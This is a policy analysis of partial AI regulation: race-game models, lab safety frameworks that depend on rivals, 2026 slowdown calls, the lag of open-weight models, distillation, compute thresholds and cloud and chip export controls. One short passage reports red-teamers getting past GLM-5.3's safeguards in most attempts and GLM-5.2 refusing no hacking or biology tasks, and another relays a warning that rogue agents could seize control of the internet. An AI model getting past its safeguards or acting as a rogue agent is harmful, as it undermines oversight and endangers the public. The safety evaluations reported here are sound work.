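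A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing only when the risk is high, but it may not know the risk until the technology is in wide use. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the risk. Before racing, two developers can promise each other to be safe. If both promise and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheater down. Developers who refuse to promise face no penalty, however unsafe they are.

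This is partial coverage by design, and in the model it works better than punishing everyone. When the risk is low, most developers make no promise and take the risk. When the risk is in the middle range, developers who promise, keep their word and punish cheats tend to become the most common type. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) reports that blanket sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour both where it is harmful and where it is useful, while sanctions tied to a promise mostly avoid reducing it where it is useful.

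In the main version, developers who make the promise keep it only with partners who have also promised, and they cut corners when they meet an outsider. The promise therefore works partly through the fourth of the critics' responses, cutting safety to keep up, which helps make staying out unattractive. That may be tolerable when an unsafe developer mostly harms itself, but it is much less reassuring if the corner-cutting endangers everyone, because the harm occurs each time a developer carries out the threat. The paper reports similar results from a variant in which some players are safe with or without a deal.

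A larger penalty also produced more safety in the middle zone. An institution that cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 was more effective there than one that cut it only to 1, the speed of an honest developer.

### A few influential developers

All of these models let every developer compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks in which most developers have a few rivals and a few "hubs" have many. It then forces the best-connected developers, one after another, to be safe permanently.

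In short races with moderate risk, converting the most connected developers (the hubs) led many others towards safety, and converting less connected developers afterwards added little. In long races, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to convert everyone. This seems to favour rules that bind only the leaders.

However, hubs are influential in this model because they compete in more races, so they earn more in total and attract imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the advantage of uneven networks largely vanished. Frontier AI also has only a handful of companies, and nearly all of them compete with one another. This resembles the fully connected case, in which no company gains special influence from its position in the network. Licensing the leaders might still influence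 the many smaller companies that copy their methods.

### When a member gains by breaking an agreement

Countries that make an agreement with each other face the same temptation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies devices that would let governments check how one another's AI chips are used, and examines when two powers would keep such an agreement.

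Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Winning is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If the first to cheat wins the race with probability *w*, neither side gains by cheating as long as *U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10% for *d*, which makes the agreement stable if *w* is below 74%. They think inspectors could detect cheating fast enough to keep *w* below that limit, since a cheater caught immediately has only slightly better than even odds of winning. If *U* is 2, the limit falls to 56%. If *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, or 33% when *U* is 1.5, cheating is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning (the paper prints 1/*U*, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*).

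The model has two players and no outsiders. Suppose we add an outsider with a probability *q* of overtaking both members while they keep their promises. Keeping the agreement is then worth only 1 − *q*. If *q* is 20% and the cheat's odds are unchanged, the limit on *w* drops from 74% to 59%. Once *q* passes about a third, the agreement is unstable even if a cheat gets no head start. In this model, a weak outsider does little harm, but a strong one can make the agreement unstable without doing anything to the members.

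Aarne and Petrie acknowledge some of the model's simplifications. Real governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more attractive than it is in the model. Governments might also respond to a small violation with more inspections instead of abandoning the agreement.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading developers have put some of this reasoning into their own policies. According to the blog Live in the Future, Anthropic changed its policy on 24 February 2026, ending a binding promise to stop development if safety fell behind.

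OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and determine that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) says that some precautions are much less valuable unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

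These clauses are the clearest evidence that outsiders can weaken careful companies' precautions, though a company may not do what it reserves the right to do. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival has a dangerous model and lacks safeguards, whatever the rival's legal status. A licensed company with poor safeguards could therefore trigger it, while a small developer years behind would not.

A licence would limit how far a company could use such a clause, since the company could not go below the legal minimum whatever its rivals did. The clauses therefore matter most for precautions beyond what the law requires. Copying today's voluntary policies into law would take away much of the companies' freedom to weaken those policies, but it would also give the companies a strong reason to lobby against the law.

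### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In a post Anthropic published in early June 2026, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, argued that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. As evidence of how far this had gone, the company said its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

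The Irish Times (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but warned that a slowdown by one company, or a badly coordinated one, could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quoted Anthropic as saying that well-funded laboratories "at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

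A few days later, Amodei told Good Morning America (2026) more bluntly that every relevant developer, including those in rival countries, would have to agree, and that the agreement would have to be verifiable. He also said he did not expect China to act responsibly in a pause. Those statements are compatible only if verification can replace trust, so his proposal depends heavily on how well inspections work.

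In late July, senior staff from competing companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking governments to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a global slowdown in an essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days earlier, it added. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that he wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. He also warned that the internet could fall under the control of large groups of rogue agents, possibly within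 six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

A sceptic can read the June conditions as convenient, because a company that will slow down only when every serious rival does, including one its chief executive distrusts, may never have to. Live in the Future points out that Anthropic asked the industry for a collective brake 101 days after giving up its own. But the blog also calls both moves individually rational, and the race models would predict both, since a company that thinks slowing down alone is useless would drop its own promise and ask for a shared one.

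The conditions are also much narrower than universal coverage. Anthropic asked for the laboratories at or near the frontier to be included, and there are few of them. By that standard, the June 2026 export controls were close to the worst possible design because they bound a single American company, while a regime that left out a hundred small start-ups would be acceptable.

### When careful developers can compete

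Supporters of partial rules reply that a developer outside the rules weakens a careful developer's incentives only if compliance is expensive and buyers don't value it. Many safety measures cost little compared with the revenue at stake. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from a model and spends $100 million testing it spends 1% of that revenue.

Delay is the larger part of the cost. If a model has about six months before something better replaces it, a 30-day wait could use up a sixth of its best selling period. The loss would be smaller if the government's review ran alongside the developer's own tests, or if customers kept paying for the previous model during the wait. The timing of a regulator's work may therefore affect leakage more than the number of tests it requires.

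Some buyers also pay for assurance. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep sensitive work with a more expensive American provider, although the assurance it wants seems to be about data security. It sends routine work to the cheapest acceptable model. If a rule made the American provider slower or more expensive, the provider would probably lose more routine work than sensitive work.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model how users could make compliance worthwhile for developers. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to do their job. It is in a developer's financial interest to be safe when the expected penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of precautions. That penalty is the fine multiplied by the share of users who adopt the system and the share of regulators who do their job.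 If the fine is three times the cost of precautions, but only half the users adopt and half the regulators do their job, the expected penalty is three-quarters of that cost, so the developer skips the precautions.

In the basic version, regulators always save money by cutting corners too, and no fine is large enough to fix that. The result improves if users can see how good a regulator is and refuse products overseen by a bad one. Regulators then depend on their reputation for income, and safe development follows, provided regulating is not too expensive. These users would treat an outsider's product like one with a bad regulator, so the outsider would lose sales.

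Users can do this only if they know something about the regulator. Under the August framework they know too little, because they cannot see which models officials have reviewed or what the review involved. Publishing the names of the reviewed models, while keeping the tests secret, would at least let users favor those models.

However, buyers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. A company choosing a model to summarise its contracts gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to design a pathogen. Buyers also can't influence a developer that keeps its best model for internal research. Customer demand can support rules about reliability and data security even when many developers are not bound by them, but rules against catastrophe have to rely on penalties, or on keeping chips from developers that penalties cannot reach.

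## How far behind outsiders are, and for how long

A partial regime can delay more capable models even if penalties and chip controls fail to stop outsiders. Suppose a rule forbids covered developers from building anything more capable than today's best models. How soon an outsider builds such a model anyway depends on the capability lag, the time outsiders need to match what covered developers can already do. A lag of five years would give governments that long to prepare or to widen the regime, but the rule would fail almost at once if the lag were only five weeks.

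Anthropic tried something similar on its own in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai had a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

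Five months was useful but not ample, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

### Three months or seven

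Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is only a rough guide to how far behind outsiders are, since Amazon's Ergo is an open model from an American company. But the best open models are Chinese, and the American framework does not reach their developers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index, whose scale stays the same over time, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as well and the open model's weights becoming public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo was 177 days behind.

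The lag grows by a day every day until an outsider releases a better model, then drops. A government estimating how long a ceiling would hold should look at the low points, because that is when outsiders reach a new level of capability. In Raschka's data, the low points are mostly between two and six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

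Outsiders take longer to match hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

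The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was at the low end of that range on short tasks and at the high end on long ones. On 70 short exercises, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

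So part of the disagreement is about subject matter. Part of it is bookkeeping:

- Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for about a month. Raschka's 64 days runs from the release of the weights.
- Epoch AI's comparison includes Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. Raschka counted only models open to the public.
- Developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

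Even two indices from the same company can disagree. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot first offered the model to customers in October, Artificial Analysis's main index scored it above Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

A lag of two or three months is probably the right figure for commercial competition, because most customers buy general ability. Five to seven months is a better guide for a ceiling meant to contain hacking. None of these studies measured the lag in designing biological weapons or automating AI research, the abilities that may matter most for a catastrophe.

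### Models nobody has released

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 running internally two months before launch, Kimi was about four months behind it, not two. Outsiders also hold models back. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it published the weights, and must have had a working version before that. A ceiling on development depends on the gap between the best models each side has built, but public tests can cover only those that are publicly available. A government could use registration to learn what the laboratories have built, but not what outsiders have.

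Regulation can also distort the measurement. If every covered developer waited 30 days for a review and outsiders kept to their own timetable, the public lag would shrink by 30 days. Someone who saw it fall from 90 days to 60 might wrongly conclude that outsiders had sped up.

Even if the lag stays constant in days, the gap in ability can widen. On Epoch AI's general index, the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about one point a month. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, as Bogaart and colleagues report, so the pace since April was about two points a month. A developer three months behind is now roughly twice as many points behind as it would have been a year ago.

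### Distillation

Outsiders can shorten the lag by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. They need access to the product but not to the model's weights, so a licence that requires the stronger model's developer to guard its weights against theft would not prevent distillation.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

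Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, its previous model, to its own changes to the architecture.

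According to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Chinese companies released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Many people took this as proof that the companies had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which She Zongming considers the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

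Neither the silence nor the release of K3.1 Pro settles much. Two months without a flagship model is not unusual, and Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or got around them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also built the model on the same base as K3, adding much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A better test would be whether Chinese developers fall steadily behind over a year or more of effective defences.

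### Published methods and cheaper training

Outsiders also learn from what leaders publish, sometimes even when the leaders withhold their methods. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did not explain how it had trained o1, but it published a chart showing that performance rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, which Raschka counts as 130 days behind o1. DeepSeek also published its training method, which other developers could then use. Knowing that an approach works can save a rival much of the search, so even a strict ban on publishing methods would not keep the lag from shrinking.

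Training and running a model of a given ability also take less computing power over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

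### Capable models below the threshold

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that cheaper training has already brought capable models below the EU's compute threshold.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | General score | EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Above |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Above |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Below |

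Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the computation, and it scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the computation GPT-4 used. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its computation inefficiently. Algorithmic progress at the usual rate over the six and a half months between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 would explain a factor of only about 1.7. Distillation may account for some of the rest. It lets a smaller model inherit performance without repeating the training run that produced it (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025).

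A threshold can be low enough to catch such models. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have covered Kimi K2.5. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, but officials then need another way to notice it.

As OpenAI's o1-mini showed, reasoning at run time weakens training thresholds even if training does not become more efficient, because the computation a model spends on answering does not count as training. Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*: using ten times as much computation per question improves a model about as much as using five times as much in training. By this rule, using 10,000 times as much per question would match a roughly 630-fold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷, even though its training stayed under both the European and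 the Californian thresholds.

Extra computation helps most with long, methodical problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. But developers have been raising that point quickly. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Each use of the model also requires computing power, so an outsider with few chips might match the frontier on a handful of tasks but could not serve millions of customers at that level. That limit would protect covered developers' sales, but it would do little to stop a group that needs help with only one attack.

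Ord considers adding run-time computation to the threshold, but the rule would then depend on how each customer used a model, and regulators could no longer identify dangerous models in advance. A second, lower threshold for models trained to reason would be easier to apply. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects more companies to reach the frontier through such methods. Regulators could then no longer rely on knowing which few companies matter, so Caputo recommends that they require more transparency and monitor data, algorithms and run-time computation as well as training.

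### A month's review and a six-month halt

Because outsiders lag, a short delay has a very different effect from a long one. Suppose outsiders are three months behind and keep their pace whatever the leaders do. If a covered developer finishes a model on day 0, outsiders match it on day 90. A 30-day review moves the release to day 30, which leaves the developer a public lead of 60 days.

The developer's researchers can start on the next model on day 0, so the review need not slow them unless it also restricts internal use, as the August framework reportedly would. The delay also doesn't accumulate, so the next model comes out 30 days late, not 60. If outsiders rely on distillation and can begin only when the product goes on sale, they catch up on day 120, and the covered developer keeps its full 90-day lead.

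A six-month halt in development, by contrast, would let the outsider reach the leaders' level after three months and, if it kept its pace, be three months ahead when the halt ended. Covered developers would have given up their lead, and a model above the ceiling would exist anyway.

That result changes if the outsider's progress depends on the leaders. Suppose half its pace comes from the leaders' outputs and half from its own research. If the leaders could cut off those outputs when the halt began, the outsider would move at half speed and take six months to catch up. If their existing models stayed on sale, it could keep learning from them and catch up at full speed in three months. After that, it would have to rely on its own research.

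| Share of the outsider's pace that depends on the leaders | Its position after six months if the leaders cut off outputs | Its position if existing models stay on sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| A quarter | 1.5 months ahead | 2.25 months ahead |
| Half | Level | 1.5 months ahead |
| Three quarters | 1.5 months behind | 0.75 months ahead |
| All | 3 months behind | Level |

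The dispute over distillation therefore bears on whether a halt by the leaders alone could work. If the American official is right that distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow, a halt combined with strong defences might preserve the leaders' position, but it would not if Moonshot is right. Without such defences, the outsider catches up within three months in every row, and its dependence affects only how far it advances after that.

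An outsider may not be able to keep its current pace. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Trying out new ideas takes more computation than repeating what others have shown to work, so a Chinese developer might slow down once it caught up. But a halt elsewhere could bring it customers, investors and researchers.

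The length of the lag matters just as much. Outsiders are five to seven months behind in hacking ability, so a six-month halt meant to contain it would end at about the time they caught up.

### How careful the outsiders are

Outsiders who exceed a ceiling do less damage if they take their own precautions, and some do. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot did this even though no American rule required it and developers usually advertise such scores.

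The method suits an open-weight model, because restoring knowledge that the model never learned takes more work than removing its trained refusals.

Still, Moonshot's precaution gave up only a small part of a very large gain, since the previous Kimi had scored just 33% on the same test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the finished model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, making it the first open model to do so. The precaution also seems to have done little commercial harm. She Zongming reports that Kimi scored 65.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

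Z.ai took much less care. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses in Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also met little resistance from the model.

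A regulator can't assume that all outsiders are equally dangerous, even when, like Moonshot and Z.ai, they work under the same Chinese rules and outside the same American ones. But a criminal who finds Kimi too limited can download GLM-5.3 instead. Moonshot's restraint therefore prevents harm only where Kimi would have been more useful to the criminal than GLM-5.3 if Moonshot hadn't left material out.

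## Finding and penalising developers outside the regime

Partial coverage also makes it harder to catch developers that break the rules. If every developer must register its large training runs, an unregistered run is evidence of a violation. With partial coverage, the run may be legal, so inspectors have to work out who is behind it and whether the law applies to them.

### What an unregistered run reveals

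Suppose developers carry out 100 large runs in a year, two of them illicit and unregistered. The authority can tell from chip sales and electricity use that all 100 are happening, but not what each one is for. If every developer must register, the two illicit runs are the only unregistered ones. If the duty covers only 60 of the 98 lawful runs, 40 runs are unregistered and only 5% of those are illicit.

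Now suppose the authority has enough staff to investigate ten unregistered runs a year and picks them at random.

| Lawful runs that must register | Unregistered runs | Share of those that are illicit | Chance of investigating a given illicit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 98 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 90 of 98 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 60 of 98 | 40 | 5% | 25% |
| None | 100 | 2% | 10% |

Gaps in the register also weaken penalties, because a developer considering cheating will discount the fine by its chance of escaping. Suppose the fine is 3% of turnover and every investigation of an illicit run succeeds. With a complete register, the developer can expect to lose the full 3%. With 40 unregistered runs, the chance of being caught falls to one in four, so the expected loss is 0.75% and the fine would have to be 12% to deter cheating equally well. Eight exempt runs would not weaken the penalty in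 this example, since the authority has the staff to check them all.

A government could fill many of the gaps at home by asking exempt developers to file only a short notice. The register would then be complete even if the heavier duties still applied to only a few companies. But the government cannot demand a notice from a developer abroad, and a lawful foreign run looks much like one moved overseas to avoid the rules.

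### Customer checks by cloud providers

The example assumes that the authority can see all 100 runs. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could supply much of that information because, for billing, they already count the hours each customer uses each type of chip.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers verify their largest customers and report high-risk ones to the government, much as banks must already verify customers and report suspicious activity. The checks would apply to any customer whose total computation approached a threshold, set at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. The provider would identify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.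 Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to finish the checks. A customer that reached the threshold without passing them would lose access.

The scheme would affect few customers. A frontier run needs thousands of connected chips and costs tens of millions of dollars, so the buyer usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

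Renting out computing also gives a government more control than selling chips does, because a provider can cut off rented computing at any point, while nobody can take back a chip once it has gone abroad. Heim and Egan stressed this in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment on the same proposal.

A provider knows how much computing a customer uses but not what the customer does with it. Training a model and running one for millions of users can both use thousands of chips, and some providers deliberately design their systems so that they cannot see customers' data. A customer's bill can also overstate the size of a training run, because experiments and failed attempts may bring the total computing to two to four times what the final run used. Providers would sometimes need to compare records with each other to recognise a single customer behind several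 accounts, and competition law may restrict this. A developer that owns its data centres has no provider to report it, so the law would need to make the developer keep the same records about itself.

The proposal nearly became law. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to write such rules, and its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify customers and report large training runs. The comment period closed in April 2024, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. But according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American cloud providers still had no binding duty in spring 2026 to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government.

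The same article describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, went unnoticed as a result when it used Amazon's cloud to run Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents.

Chip export rules have since introduced a limited version of customer checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). An exporter seeking a licence must describe how the buyer will stop prohibited users from gaining remote access, and must list certain intended remote customers in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License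 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These checks protect against military use, but officials learn little from them about whether a customer is training a frontier model.

### Closing the market to outsiders

A government that cannot punish a developer may still be able to punish its customers. McKernon and colleagues would enforce their proposed registry mainly in this way. Any business that used a frontier model would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as an American pharmacy must check that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor. The government would publish a searchable list of registered models and issue hard-to-forge digital certificates. It would fine businesses that ignored the rule, and would also fine the developer in proportion to its turnover.

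The method needs few inspectors because every customer has a reason to ask for proof. It works best for sales between businesses, because a phone maker or search engine company has a lot to lose. McKernon and colleagues think prosecuting members of the public would be a poor use of money.

Incomplete coverage also makes it harder for buyers to tell illegal models from exempt ones. A business needs to check only models that meet the registry's criteria, so when a model is missing from the list, the business has to decide whether the developer broke the law or the model was too small to qualify. A careful buyer could ask the developer for a written guarantee, but one attracted by a low price might assume that the model was exempt.

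The EU's AI Act puts pressure on developers directly by making access to European customers depend on compliance. That condition and the threat of fines give the Commission considerable power over a developer with a large European business. But a company with no customers, staff or bank accounts in Europe loses almost nothing if the Commission bans its product, and officials would struggle to collect a fine.

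Governments can also refuse to buy from developers outside the regime. The House chairs who named DoorDash and Airbnb as users of Chinese models in November also recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. They warned that companies would need years to remove the models, and wanted the United States to build up its own open models to replace them.

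A procurement ban is easy to impose because it is a condition in a contract, and it can influence firms that hope to win government work. But it would not stop a delivery company with no federal contracts from using a Chinese model to analyse its routes. The House chairs were also worried specifically about Chinese models, so their ban would exclude a well-tested Chinese model and admit a poorly tested American one. To enforce safety rules, a ban would have to depend on how a developer behaves.

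American officials have considered broader measures. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence.

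All these measures work by reducing an outsider's sales, so they do nothing about a developer that keeps its best model for its own use or whose government pays for its research.

### Chips bought and chips rented

Controls on computing power can reach a developer that sells nothing abroad. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but for four years those restrictions applied mainly to physical chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to a client note from the law firm Wiley (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

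The US government tried several ways to close this gap in 2026. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US permission to export AI chips to any country (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). At the end of May, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever their subsidiaries operate (Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026)). This requirement covers chips that Chinese firms buy abroad, but they can still rent chips from other companies.

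The rule that took effect on 19 November deals with renting. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies worldwide.
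- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also takes account of the precision of the arithmetic. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
- Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
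- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

An Nvidia H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. At the efficiency MIRI assumes in its draft agreement, that many would take about five months to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the EU's threshold. This is far too slow to compete at the frontier, which needs much larger clusters. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

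The United States has no direct authority over a data centre in Malaysia that rents to a Chinese customer. But the owner will want new chips in a few years, and nearly all the good ones depend on American technology. Washington can therefore put pressure on the owner by threatening to withhold them.

That hold is limited because the rule does not affect data centres inside China or chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows about the eventual customer, which compulsory customer checks would have provided. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access. The House had passed the bill by the spring. Issues in Science and Technology argues that it would work only if cloud providers had a strong system for identifying customers.

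The November rule has a larger weakness as a means of enforcing safety rules. It may slow Chinese developers down, but it gives them no reason to become more careful, because it applies according to where a customer is headquartered and how much computing it rents. Moonshot, which removed hacking material from its training data, faces the same restriction as Z.ai, which took much less care. Under Belfield's proposal, a country could earn access to chips by regulating its developers well.

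### First effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The company expects that interval would grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer interval between releases would increase the capability lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. If every release started two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and releases were six months apart, Moonshot's best model would be two to eight months behind, or five on average. If releases were a year apart, it would be two to fourteen months behind, or eight on average. Outsiders as a group would fall behind by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in the meantime.

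Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Z.ai, however, has already missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' improving defences against distillation. The same person said the new chip rule could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

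This is better evidence that distillation matters than the two quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it comes from somebody familiar with a particular project. It also makes the chip rule's effect hard to isolate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that Chinese developers are losing access to American chips and to the outputs of American models at the same time.

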